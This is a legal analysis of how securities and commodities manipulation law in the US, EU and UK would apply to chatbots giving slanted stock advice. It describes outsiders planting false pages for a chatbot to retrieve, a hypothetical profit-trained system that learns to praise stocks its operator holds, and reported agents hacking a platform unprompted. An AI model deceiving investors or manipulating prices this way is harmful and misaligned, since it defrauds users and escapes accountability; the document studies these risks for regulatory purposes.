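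## What must be proved under market manipulation law

A regulator must prove every element of an offence, meaning each fact the law requires, before it can punish the small operator that slants its answers and starts again under another name. The laws differ mainly in what the accused must have known or intended, and in whether the price must have moved. Legislators and judges developed them for brokers, traders and newsletter writers, so applying them to a chatbot involves some guesswork.

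### US securities: misleading trades and misleading words

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers manipulation by trading. The regulator must show that someone made a series of trades in a security, that the trades created active trading or moved the price, and that their purpose was to get other people to buy or sell. A clear example is two friends selling the same shares back and forth at rising prices so that outsiders think demand is growing.

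Section 9(a)(2) is a poor fit for the employee in the pump company example, who bought quietly and sold later, while the chatbot's users pushed the price up. It would matter more if the employee also bought heavily to make the stock look popular. It might also apply to an operator whose AI agents trade for customers, because the operator would arguably be making the trades itself.

Section 10(b) of the same Act is a better fit. It prohibits using any "manipulative or deceptive device" that breaks the SEC's rules, in connection with buying or selling a security. The main rule is Rule 10b-5, set out in eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*. Part (a) covers schemes to defraud, and part (c) covers conduct that works as a fraud. Part (b) covers false statements about material facts and statements that mislead by omitting such facts. A fact is material if a reasonable investor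 would probably consider it important.

Unfair conduct violates section 10(b) only if it involves deception or manipulation. The Supreme Court held this in *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), where a company that owned 95% of a lumber business forced out the remaining shareholders at $150 a share, though they believed the shares were worth at least $772. The Court rejected their claim because the company had told them everything relevant. By manipulation, it meant practices that mislead investors about the market, such as fake trades and rigged prices. If the chatbot's answer had been otherwise true and had disclosed that the operator owned shares in the pump company and would sell them that week, the operator would have a strong defence.

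The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence cannot violate part (b) of the rule, but a half-truth can. A chatbot that praises the pump company's order book but omits that the largest customer has just cancelled has told a half-truth, while never mentioning the company at all is pure silence.

The regulator must also prove scienter, which is the intent to deceive or, in many US courts, extreme recklessness. This requirement comes from *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), in which customers of a small brokerage firm sued its auditors for failing to notice that the firm's president was stealing customers' money. The Supreme Court held that carelessness was not enough under section 10(b). Courts that accept recklessness usually define it as ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it.

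*Aaron v. SEC* (1980) applied the same requirement to cases that the SEC brings, but found an exception in parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities. Section 17(a)(1), on schemes to defraud, requires scienter, but negligence is enough under section 17(a)(2), on obtaining money or property through a misleading statement, and section 17(a)(3), on practices that work as a fraud on the buyer.

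The SEC relied on only those two provisions in a February 2026 case, described in the SEC's *Christopher B. Ferguson and Brian P. McFadden*. Edison Nation issued a press release, and its share price rose from $1.67 to $4.96 by the time the market opened. The SEC alleged that McFadden then sold 33,290 shares for an illicit profit of about $75,208. Both men settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

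A negligence charge under Section 17(a) fits much better when the careless party was also selling the stock. An operator that let its chatbot repeat a planted story but owns no shares in the pumped company isn't selling any, and it may have gained nothing from the false story except its usual subscription fees.

### Whose statement is a chatbot's answer?

A person who slants a chatbot does not write the answers that users read. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and over whether and how to communicate it. The Court compared the maker to the person who delivers a speech, as opposed to the speechwriter. The operator is the most likely maker of a chatbot's answers under that test, even though nobody at the company approves each one. An employee who secretly edits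 the system prompt looks more like the speechwriter.

*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) makes it easier for the regulator to reach people who spread a false statement but did not "make" it. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed investors a message with content supplied by his boss. It said a company had $10 million in assets, when it had less than $400,000. Lorenzo was not the maker of the statement, but the Supreme Court held that someone who knowingly spreads a false statement in order to defraud can still be liable under parts (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5. An employee who rigs a chatbot's prompt, or an outsider who plants false pages, could therefore be liable for the scheme regardless of who "makes" the chatbot's answer. The decision doesn't help the regulator against an operator that spreads a planted story without knowing it is false.

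The SEC does not have to prove that any investor relied on a false statement or lost money. Private investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must prove both, so they would have to show that the AI advice caused their loss.

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act requires anyone who publicises a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer to disclose the payment and its amount. The SEC need not show that the publicity was false. In 2022 Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle SEC charges that she had promoted a crypto token on Instagram without disclosing a $250,000 fee. An operator that secretly sold the pump company a place in its chatbot's answers would risk similar charges. If the money came from an ordinary shareholder, section 17(b) might not apply, but hiding the payment could still make the recommendation misleading under Rule 10b-5.

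### Scalping

In the pump company example, the chatbot's praise might be entirely true, and the deception would be the employee's hidden plan to sell. The leading case on this practice, known as scalping, is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The firm sent a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions in 1960 it bought shares shortly before recommending them as long-term investments, then sold them at a profit when the price rose a few days later. The Supreme Court held that concealing these trades from clients was a fraud. *Your Word Is Your Bond*, in the New York Law Journal, explains that this is so even if the recommendations were sincere. Clients need to know about the adviser's trades to judge whether the advice is meant to serve them or the adviser.

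As an investment adviser, Capital Gains owed its clients special duties. In *Zweig v. Hearst Corp.* (1979), a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning under Rule 10b-5 to a newspaper columnist who had bought a company's shares at a discount and then praised it in print.

Two recent cases extend this to social media. Steven Gallagher sold small stocks while urging Twitter followers to buy them. In September 2025, a jury found Gallagher liable to the SEC for fraud involving all 31 stocks in the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Penny Stock Promoter ‘Alexander Delarge’ Liable to SEC for Fraud* (2025). Gallagher had no client relationship with the followers, but the judge had ruled earlier that Gallagher took on a duty to tell the whole truth, including about the sales, by choosing to tweet about the stocks.

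The other case is the criminal conviction of Andrew Left, an analyst who published as Citron Research. In November 2018, with Nvidia's shares at about $143.64, Left tweeted that Citron was buying and expected to see $165 before $120. Less than two hours later, with the price at $150 to $151, Left sold all the positions taken before the tweet, for a profit of at least $960,000. The Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* describes this as part of a scheme that earned at least $21 million. In June 2026 a jury found Left guilty on 13 counts and not guilty on four. Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) points out that the government's case did not depend on Left's research being untrue.

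Left had published a disclaimer about possible trades. According to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*, prosecutors argued that someone who knows they will trade cannot just say they "may". Critics of the verdict think the judge's jury instruction on half-truths was wrong, and Left has said he will appeal. If the prosecutors' reasoning survives on appeal, a line in a chatbot's terms of use saying that staff "may hold" recommended investments would do little to protect an operator that had already planned to sell.

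The employee who reads the chatbot's logs and buys a stock before its honest answers attract other buyers has not deceived the users. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a *Wall Street Journal* reporter had likewise written honest columns, but he leaked their contents to stockbrokers, who made about $690,000 by trading before publication. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions for mail and wire fraud, because the newspaper's unpublished plans were its property, but divided equally on securities fraud. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Court accepted that secretly trading on confidential information, in breach of a duty to its source, is securities fraud. The employee could be guilty on the same basis, with the operator as the victim.

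### Adviser or publisher

The SEC has to prove less if the operator counts as an investment adviser. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, and an adviser can violate one of its anti-fraud provisions, section 206(2), through negligence alone. An operator would therefore prefer to count as a publisher rather than an adviser.

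The Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication of "general and regular circulation". Christopher Lowe had lost the right to work as a registered adviser after criminal convictions, but kept selling investment newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered the newsletters. They gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice and offered commentary rather than a promoter's sales material, and Lowe did not time them to particular market events.

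A chatbot's answers meet these conditions only in part. A list of cheap manufacturers that any user might get is fairly impersonal, but a portfolio based on someone's age, savings and fear of losses is not. A chatbot also lacks regular circulation in the ordinary sense, because it produces each answer on request. An operator that slanted its answers to sell its own shares would struggle to call them disinterested. However, the operator of a free chatbot could argue that nobody pays it for advice.

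An early internet case suggests that courts will look beyond a defendant's claim to be a publisher. Yun Soo Oh Park, known online as Tokyo Joe, sold stock picks through a website, email and a chat room. The SEC accused him of scalping, and he claimed to be a publisher. A federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss the case in 2000, and Park settled the following year.

Scalping would still be illegal if this argument succeeded, because the exclusion removes only the duties under the Advisers Act. Rule 10b-5 applies to everyone, and the court in *Zweig* applied it to a columnist.

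### The Atlas Trading prosecutions

The closest precedent for a crowd of private investors following the same slanted tips is the case against the promoters linked to Atlas Trading, an online forum. In December 2022 prosecutors charged eight people with securities fraud. The SEC's civil case became public the same day (Tomaso and Casady, 2022, *SEC Charges Eight ‘Stock-Picking Gurus’ on Twitter with $100M Scam*). According to Bloomberg Law's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers’ Pump-and-Dump Appeal*, the defendants together had nearly two million followers, and the forum had more than 250,000 members. Prosecutors allege that the defendants bought a stock, posted misleading claims to encourage followers to buy it, and then secretly sold. One of the alleged claims was that they were keeping their own shares. The alleged profit was $114 million.

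The prosecutors used section 1348 of the federal criminal code, which requires a scheme to deprive someone of money or property. This requirement, which doesn't apply in an SEC case under section 10(b), nearly ended the prosecution. The followers had bought shares on the open market at the market price, so they received what they had paid for. The defendants argued that the followers had lost only accurate information. The Supreme Court had held in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that depriving someone of valuable information is not enough for federal fraud.

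Judge Andrew Hanen dismissed the indictment in March 2024. Vinson & Elkins' *Insider Scoop the DOJ Struggles to Prosecute Insider Trading* explains that the judge required an intent to harm the victims as well as to deceive them. The defendants had wanted to get rich, and in Hanen's view any harm to followers was incidental.

The Supreme Court then decided *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), in which a contractor had won public work by falsely promising to use a disadvantaged business as a subcontractor. The Court held that using a material lie to get someone's money is fraud, even if the victim receives equal value in return. In October 2025 the appeals court reinstated the Atlas indictment on that basis. Writing for the court in *United States of America versus Edward Constantinescu*, Engelhardt (2025) called the defendants' claim that they meant to profit and not to harm anyone "a distinction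 without a difference".

This lets prosecutors answer the argument that chatbot users who bought at the market price lost nothing. But Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, thinks the decision leaves open how a court should identify the "object" of a scheme. The question matters here because the users' money goes to whoever sold them the shares, and the manipulator may have sold only some of them.

The prosecutions have produced one guilty plea, from Daniel Knight, and no trial. The latest account is *Case Status*, by Matlock, a defendant who maintains his innocence. In April 2026 the case was pending before a new judge with no trial date. Matlock argues that securities fraud requires a false statement about the company, and that posts such as "holding" concern only the person posting. The verdicts against Left and Gallagher weigh against his argument, but the appeals court did not have to decide the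 issue because the defendants had conceded, for the appeal, that the indictment adequately alleged deception.

Even a conviction in the Atlas case would not settle how the law applies to tips from a chatbot. The Atlas defendants allegedly lied about their own trading, whereas a chatbot that recommends a stock normally doesn't mention who owns it. A prosecutor would have to argue that users reasonably assumed the answer was independent, so omitting the hidden interest made it a half-truth. Because the answers are private, the prosecutor would also need the operator's logs or the users' own copies to show what users read.

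### US commodities

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices US markets in futures and other contracts based on commodities such as wheat, oil and bitcoin. Under its traditional test for manipulation, it must prove that the accused could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the accused caused the artificial price, and that they specifically intended to do so. Recklessness is not enough. A price is artificial if it doesn't reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe what the price would otherwise have been.

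The CFTC has rarely won a contested case under this test. In *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), it accused the trading firm DRW of pushing up the price of an interest-rate contract by repeatedly bidding in the period that determined the day's official price. The judge found that DRW had honestly believed the contract was worth more than the market price and had been willing to trade at its bids. The CFTC had proved neither an artificial price nor an intent to create one. Users who buy on a chatbot's advice also make genuine purchases, so the CFTC would have to argue that the price was artificial because the advice behind those purchases was false.

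Since 2011 the CFTC has had an easier option, Rule 180.1, which it modelled on Rule 10b-5. The rule covers deceptive schemes and misleading statements in connection with futures, swaps and sales of commodities. Proving recklessness is enough, and the CFTC doesn't have to show that the price was artificial or even that it moved. In 2021 the agency used the rule against the software entrepreneur John McAfee and his associate Jimmy Gale Watson. It alleged that they bought digital tokens, promoted them on Twitter and sold as the price rose. McAfee died that year, and Watson settled in 2022.

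The soda ash case shows how much the choice of rule matters. If Sun Zheyuan had published the false articles to profit on a US futures market, the four-part test would have required the CFTC to separate the articles' effect on the price from the effects of everything else happening in the soda ash trade. Under Rule 180.1, it could have focused on the false articles and Sun's knowledge and trades.

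### The EU and UK

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation has applied since 2016. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and the rules described here are essentially the same in both. The regulation also bans attempted manipulation, so a scheme can break it without moving the price.

Article 12 defines manipulation in several ways. Article 12(1)(a) covers trades, orders and "any other behaviour" that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of an investment, or that holds its price at an abnormal or artificial level. It does not mention intent. The accused can avoid liability by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator has accepted. Article 12(1)(b) covers deceptive conduct that affects, or is likely to affect, a price.

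In 2010 the English Court of Appeal decided a case about Winterflood, a market maker whose trades had supported an artificially high share price. The court held that the regulator did not have to prove that Winterflood meant to mislead anyone. It was applying an earlier UK law, but the wording of the current law suggests that this proof is still not required.

Article 12(1)(c) sets a separate test for spreading information. The information must give, or be likely to give, false or misleading signals, or be likely to hold the price at an artificial level. The person who spread it must also have known, or "ought to have known", that it was false or misleading. A regulator might try to avoid this knowledge requirement by treating a chatbot's answers as "any other behaviour" under Article 12(1)(a). A court would probably resist this, because it would make the requirement pointless.

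"Ought to have known" is easier to prove than scienter, because it depends on what a careful person in the same position would have realised. If planted pages claim that the pump company has won a large order, an operator with millions of users can hardly be expected to check every page its chatbot retrieves. But if the company tells the operator on Monday that the order is fake, and the chatbot is still repeating the claim on Thursday, the operator has a much weaker excuse. There is no settled standard for how quickly it would have to act.

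Article 12(2)(d) directly covers scalping, where someone takes a position in an investment, voices an opinion about it in traditional or electronic media, and then profits from the effect on the price without having properly disclosed the conflict of interest when voicing the opinion. It applies even if the opinion is honest and correct. Left's Nvidia trades would easily fit this description. It is less clear that an employee who changes a system prompt has "voiced an opinion", since the chatbot produces the words and users don't know the employee exists.

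Article 20 adds duties that apply even without manipulation. People who produce or spread investment recommendations must take reasonable care to present them objectively, and must disclose their interests and conflicts. Under the detailed rules, firms that specialise in recommendations must disclose a net holding above 0.5% of a company's share capital. For the $40 million pump company, the threshold is $200,000. They must also disclose a smaller holding if it could reasonably be expected to affect their objectivity.

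These duties may not cover a general-purpose chatbot. If an operator's main business is something other than investment recommendations, Article 20 covers only information that directly proposes an investment decision. "Buy this company's shares" would count, but a glowing description of the company's products might not. The recommendation must also be intended for the public or for distribution channels, and the detailed rules exclude personal advice to a client if the advice is unlikely to become public. If a chatbot gives much the same answer to 10,000 people in private conversations, those answers could be classed as either public recommendations or personal advice.

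Criminal cases also require proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness. EU law obliges most member states to treat serious manipulation as a crime when it is intentional. In the UK, the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to mislead investors by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement.

### Applying the law to the four cases

Existing law most easily covers an insider who slants a chatbot's answers about a stock while hiding a plan to sell it. It is hard to prove that the insider changed the chatbot to deceive, because operators routinely rewrite prompts and replace sources for ordinary reasons. The best evidence of intent would be that the insider bought the stock shortly before the change.

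In a case against an outsider, a regulator may not need to prove that the chatbot repeated anything. A false web page about the pump company is itself a misleading statement to the public, and someone who knowingly publishes it to profit from the shares can break Rule 10b-5 or Article 12(1)(c) even if no AI system reads it. The chatbot's answers help show how much harm the page did. But if the pages contain only flattering opinions, the regulator has to find something false or misleading in them, such as a fake reviewer or a hidden shareholding.

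When a system has learned to influence investors, nobody may have the intent that US law requires, unless a person knew what it was doing and let it continue. Courts or legislators could attribute intent to the operator or replace the requirement. EU and UK regulators may not need such a change if the system also trades, because its orders could give misleading signals under Article 12(1)(a) whatever anyone intended.

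Honest herding breaks none of these rules, because the users really want the shares and the operator has told them its model's results. This changes if the operator learns that the advice is false and keeps giving it.

| Case | US securities | US commodities | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted by an insider | Likely violation of Rule 10b-5. Hardest to prove: scienter. | Likely violation of Rule 180.1. Hardest: scienter, or an artificial price under the four-part test. | Likely violation of Article 12. Hardest: that the insider spread the information or voiced the opinion. |
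| Corrupted by an outsider | Outsider likely liable, operator usually not. Hardest: scienter, which requires identifying who planted the material. | Outsider likely liable under Rule 180.1. Hardest: scienter, or causation under the four-part test. | Outsider likely liable. Hardest against the operator: that it ought to have known. |
| Learned by the system | Probably no violation unless a person knew or was extremely reckless. Hardest: scienter. | Probably no violation on the same basis. Hardest: scienter, or specific intent under the four-part test. | Possible violation. Hardest: misleading signals for its trades, and what the operator ought to have known for its words. |
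| Honest but similar | No violation. Missing element: deception. | No violation. Missing elements: deception under Rule 180.1, and specific intent under the four-part test. | Probably no violation. Missing element: false or misleading signals. |

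## Who is responsible when an AI acts without human intent

Most fraud cases depend on showing that somebody meant to deceive. When an AI system has learned to influence investors because doing so is profitable, there may be no such person. Courts usually treat an employee's intent as the company's own, so a sales manager's lie to a customer counts as the company's lie. A court can't do the same with an AI system, because in law it is not a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard American summary of the law on acting for others, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In the UK, *The Mills Review*, the FCA's July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, notes that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one.

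Some US courts will infer that a company knew something without identifying which employee knew it. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), a federal appeals court imagined General Motors announcing sales of a million SUVs when it had sold none. Senior people must have approved such an announcement, and some of them must have known it was false. But nobody approves each of a chatbot's answers, so this reasoning is little help.

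### A system that promotes what it owns

Suppose a small investment firm trades $5 million of its own money in small companies. It licenses a model from a large AI developer and trains it further to manage the portfolio, with profit as the reward. The system also answers the public's questions in a free app. An ordinary broker handles its orders. After a few weeks the app starts praising the pump company whenever the portfolio holds its shares, and stops once the portfolio has sold them. Nobody told it to do this. After three months an engineer notices the pattern and reports it, but the managers leave the system running for another three months. The firm makes an extra $50,000 a month throughout.

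Byrd's simulated trader is the closest experiment to this, though its extra profits may have been due to chance. There is also evidence that rewarding a system for profit can lead it to manipulate prices through trades alone. In 2023, Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman simulated a market with one trader whose outside holdings were valued using a benchmark, a reference price calculated from trades. Reinforcement learning produced strategies that did worse in the market but gained more on the outside holdings by shifting the benchmark.

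### Recklessness in running the system

The managers are most exposed to liability for the last three months, when they knew what the app was doing and kept $150,000 of profit from it. A US regulator could argue that they acted with scienter, because they let the app keep misleading people after they found out.

The first $150,000 is harder to reach because the regulator would have to show that the danger was so obvious that the managers must have seen it when they connected a profit-seeking system to a public app. Each published experiment or official warning strengthens that argument against the next firm.

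Managers can't always protect themselves by refusing to investigate. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. That doesn't cover managers who never considered the question. The rule therefore discourages firms from testing, because the engineer's report is the best evidence against the managers, and a firm that tested nothing might have been safer from liability.

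A regulator may do better to focus on the decisions people did make. The managers knew from the start that the firm owned shares and that its app recommended shares without disclosing the firm's holdings. That hidden interest could be the deception, as in the scalping cases. The firm would reply that an app that discusses thousands of stocks will sometimes mention one the firm owns, and that nobody planned to trade against the advice.

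### Failure to supervise

The SEC can punish a broker or investment adviser for failing to supervise staff reasonably, but the law refers to a violation by "another person" under the firm's supervision. If only software was involved, there may be no such person. Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act has the same gap, because it makes those who control a wrongdoer share the liability only when the wrongdoer is a person.

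Rules that directly require firms to have controls avoid this problem. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of erroneous orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Although nobody at Knight intended the orders, the SEC obtained a $12 million penalty the following year under its Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to have systems that block such orders. But the rule covers orders, not what a chatbot tells investors, and it applies only to brokers. The firm in the example trades its own money and might be neither a broker nor an adviser.

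In the UK, the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives at regulated firms responsible for particular parts of the business and requires them to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. The Mills Review describes five levels of AI use, from a tool that a person operates to a system that acts within set limits while a person watches. It concludes that the regime works well for the first three levels. At the fifth, which fits the app and its portfolio, the executive is still accountable but would struggle to show meaningful control. After the engineer's report, the regime could hold the managers responsible without proof that they meant to deceive anyone, but only if the FCA regulated the firm.

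### Inferring intent from the design

Courts have already inferred a person's intent from a program. Michael Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks in 2011 by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel before they executed. His software did this in fractions of a second. Its programmer testified that Coscia wanted large orders that would act "like a decoy". A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the verdict, relying partly on how the software worked.

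Coscia had asked for decoy orders, whereas the firm in the example asked only for profit, which every trading firm wants from its software. The inference of intent would be stronger if the training had also rewarded the system when app users bought the stock after it did, because there is no innocent reason to reward that. A regulator should look for rewards and performance targets that make sense only if the firm wants the public to move the price.

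In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court assessed what the trading firm B2C2 knew by looking at what its programmer knew and believed when writing its software. In 2017, the software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange Quoine, which then cancelled the trades. Quoine argued that B2C2 must have known the trades were a mistake, but the court ruled for B2C2. The software followed fixed rules, so its behaviour could be traced to the programmer's choices. That approach works less well for a system that finds its own strategy, and the trial judge had left open how the law should treat AI that might be said to have a mind of its own.

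### Liability without intent

In the example, the SEC could act under existing law without proving intent. The firm sold the pump company's shares while its own app was misleading buyers, so the SEC could use the parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act that require only negligence. It would have to show that the app's answers were misleading and that a reasonably careful firm would have separated the app from the portfolio's rewards, or tested it. The SEC might recover all $300,000 this way, but negligence would not support a criminal conviction, which requires a wilful violation.

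Legislators could go further and make those who deploy an AI model responsible for its conduct unless they took reasonable steps to prevent the violation. The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2023 that did not become law, would have done this. Section 11 of the Securities Act already works in a similar way for share offerings. A company is liable for false statements in its offering document even if it made them innocently, but the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly.

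Suppose keeping the trading rewards out of the app's training would cost the firm $100,000. Without that step, there is a 10% chance that the app will learn to promote the firm's holdings and cost investors $3 million, so the expected loss is $300,000. Spending the $100,000 is worthwhile if the firm must pay for the harm regardless of intent. But if the firm pays only when a regulator proves scienter, and the regulator can do so in only one such case in five, the firm's expected bill falls to $60,000 and taking the risk is cheaper.

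The strongest objection to holding firms liable without proof of intent is that a careful firm could face a large bill for behaviour that experts could not have predicted, and might stop offering useful advice. A defence for firms that took reasonable steps reduces that risk, but someone has to decide which steps are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. The rule would also have to define what the firm did wrong without referring to intent. An app's praise for a stock might be accurate, so the rule would need to prohibit something more specific, such as recommending a stock without disclosing that the app's operator owns it.

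### The developer, the broker and the user

The developer that licensed the model to the firm would be hard to hold liable, because it didn't choose the reward or know what the portfolio held. The SEC can pursue someone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to another's violation, but selling a general tool is unlikely to qualify. Prosecutors struggled to convict even a developer of custom software. In 2018 they charged the programmer Jitesh Thakkar with helping a client, Navinder Sarao, to spoof. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2019. A developer that runs its own chatbot is also the operator, so it bears more responsibility.

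The broker saw only orders to buy and sell shares. It would be more exposed to liability if it had supplied the system or recommended it to customers. In June 2026, seven members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the SEC about brokers that let customers connect outside AI agents. They said these brokers' disclosures disclaim any control, supervision or auditing of the agents (Office of Congressman Foster, 2026). LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that Robinhood's customer contracts don't settle what the law requires of the company.

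Users of the app are victims, but someone could also run a similar system alone, for example by giving an agent a brokerage account and a social media login and telling it to make money. If the agent praises shares it holds, the instruction alone is poor evidence that the person intended to deceive. Scienter is much easier to argue if the person reads the posts, sees the profits and lets the agent continue.

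### Whether Congress should act

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, thinks existing US law will be inadequate for AI agents. His five-part series, *Agentic AI And Securities Law* (Hall, 2026), presents US crypto regulation as a warning of what could happen with them. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) reports his argument that securities law "depends on pinpointing who decided what, and why", while agents can pursue a goal for long periods without a human directing each step. The problem is especially serious for manipulation law, which has always been based on the assumption that an actor intends to mislead the market. Hall therefore wants Congress to act promptly, in place of the trial-and-error enforcement that the SEC used with crypto. Davis Polk quotes him as saying that the important questions will be which system produced an outcome and who is responsible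 for putting it into the market.

Hall's question is easy to answer for the investment firm, because the same company trained the system, released it and kept the profits. It would be harder if one company supplied the model, another trained it to trade and a third ran the app. Hall returned to the subject after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face without human instruction. *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* asks whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

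The best reply to Hall is that negligence law would already cover the firm in the example, so the missing defendant is mainly a problem for criminal law and Rule 10b-5. Legislating too early is also risky, because a statute that defined an AI agent badly could take years to correct. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fear agentic AI. Fear Congress doing nothing about it* calls for Congress to start consulting lawyers and industry now but not to write "premature rules for a technology that is still taking shape". However, investors harmed in the meantime would depend on how courts apply the old rules.

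In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins favors adapting existing rules and calls it a mistake to treat AI as a break with history that needs an entirely new regime. He compares it with electronic trading in the 1990s, when the SEC first issued case-by-case guidance and later wrote rules to suit the new markets. He says that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use. He accepts that opaque models make it harder to understand how decisions are reached and by whom, and that errors could spread quickly through widely used tools.

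If courts applied that principle of responsibility to the investment firm, it would be liable for all six months. But the SEC can't remove the scienter requirement from section 10(b), because the Supreme Court based it on the words of the statute. Atkins's argument about crypto also supports Hall. In the same speech, he urges Congress to pass a crypto bill, the CLARITY Act, because he considers legislation the most powerful way to make rules last, but he does not explain why AI should be different.

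Gabriel Rauterberg, who wrote *Reinforcement Learning, Algorithms, and Manipulation Law* with Michael Barr and others, expects AI to push regulators away from punishing individuals and towards rules that apply before any harm occurs and shape the whole system of traders and information (*How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, 2025). In the example, such a rule might prohibit training a public chatbot on the operator's trading profits, and a breach would be punishable even if the app never misled anyone. This approach suits learned behaviour, for which punishing a culprit is least effective. The main objection is that regulators have to know which designs are dangerous before they can ban them, and Atkins warns that the SEC should not "cement today's technology as the standard for tomorrow". A small operator that plans to disappear after a few weeks may also ignore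 the rule.

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, made three broader proposals in *The New Market Manipulation* (2017), written before today's chatbots: stronger standards for the intermediaries that handle trades and information, better cybersecurity, and simpler long-term investing by the public. Stronger standards may not help if private chatbot answers pass through no intermediary able to check them. Cybersecurity would help against an outsider who corrupts a chatbot, but not against a system that learns from its own rewards. An investor who holds only index funds has little to lose from the pump company, but people who ask for stock tips have already rejected that simple strategy.

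### Which AI companies US regulators can reach

Anti-fraud rules apply to everyone, but the duties to supervise staff, keep records and put clients first fall mostly on registered brokers and advisers. The operator of a general chatbot might avoid these duties by counting as a publisher, though less easily when the chatbot's answers are tailored to the user. If an AI agent also places trades, a broker may be involved as well as an adviser. LexBlog asks whether the adviser would then be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers. The SEC might answer this question only through individual enforcement cases, which could take years to litigate.

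In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have avoided the question of intent. A broker or adviser that used predictive technology to interact with investors would have had to identify any conflict of interest, and eliminate or neutralise it if it put the firm's interests ahead of the investors'. A system that advises customers but whose reward depends on the firm's portfolio clearly has such a conflict. Critics objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets and simple models. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Even if adopted, it would not have covered a chatbot operator that was neither a broker nor an adviser.

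The House members encouraged the SEC to revisit the issues in that proposal. Their letter says that AI developers have so far operated largely outside securities regulation, and puts 13 questions to the agency. Several bear directly on responsibility:

- What liability does a developer have when its agent trades for retail investors?
- When must an agent or its developer register as a broker or adviser?
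- Does a customer's choice of an outside agent reduce the broker's obligations?
- Are the SEC's powers sufficient, or does Congress need to act?

The members also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents herding, manipulating markets or acting on planted information. They requested answers by July 31, 2026, but no reply from the SEC appears to be public. The letter's weakness is that reviving the 2023 approach would not by itself bring developers under the SEC's rules, although its questions about registration are aimed at that gap.

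### Where the UK draws the line

UK companies need FCA authorisation if they carry out a listed financial activity as a business. The Mills Review describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, and guidance as information that may narrow the options without making such a recommendation. A chatbot that explains what a pension is gives guidance, but one that learns a user's age, savings and attitude to risk, then tells the user to buy shares in the pump company, is much closer to giving advice.

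The FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, while tools built specifically for financial advice would probably be inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The lawyer Gareth Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), calling for serious scrutiny of the FCA's view that users of these chatbots are not receiving regulated advice. UK legislation gives his objection some support. Since 2018, regulated advice has meant only personal recommendations for most authorised firms, but for unauthorised companies the older, wider definition still covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. "Buy this company's shares" could meet that definition even if the advice uses no personal details. The operator might reply that it provides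 a general information service and is not in the business of advising investors.

The Mills Review supports keeping the current framework, which it considers sound where AI supports human decisions. However, it warns that influence over those decisions is moving to companies the FCA does not regulate. It recommends that the FCA review general-purpose LLMs within three to six months. The Treasury could then use its Designated Activities Regime to regulate a specific activity without requiring the whole company to seek authorisation. In the longer term, the review recommends seeking stronger powers for the FCA, including direct powers under consumer protection law.

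These proposals could apply to a chatbot operator without proof of intent, but only once somebody has decided which activity to regulate. Until then, the Senior Managers Regime does not fill the gap, because having a named executive inside a bank or broker is less useful the more freely a general chatbot operates outside the FCA's remit.

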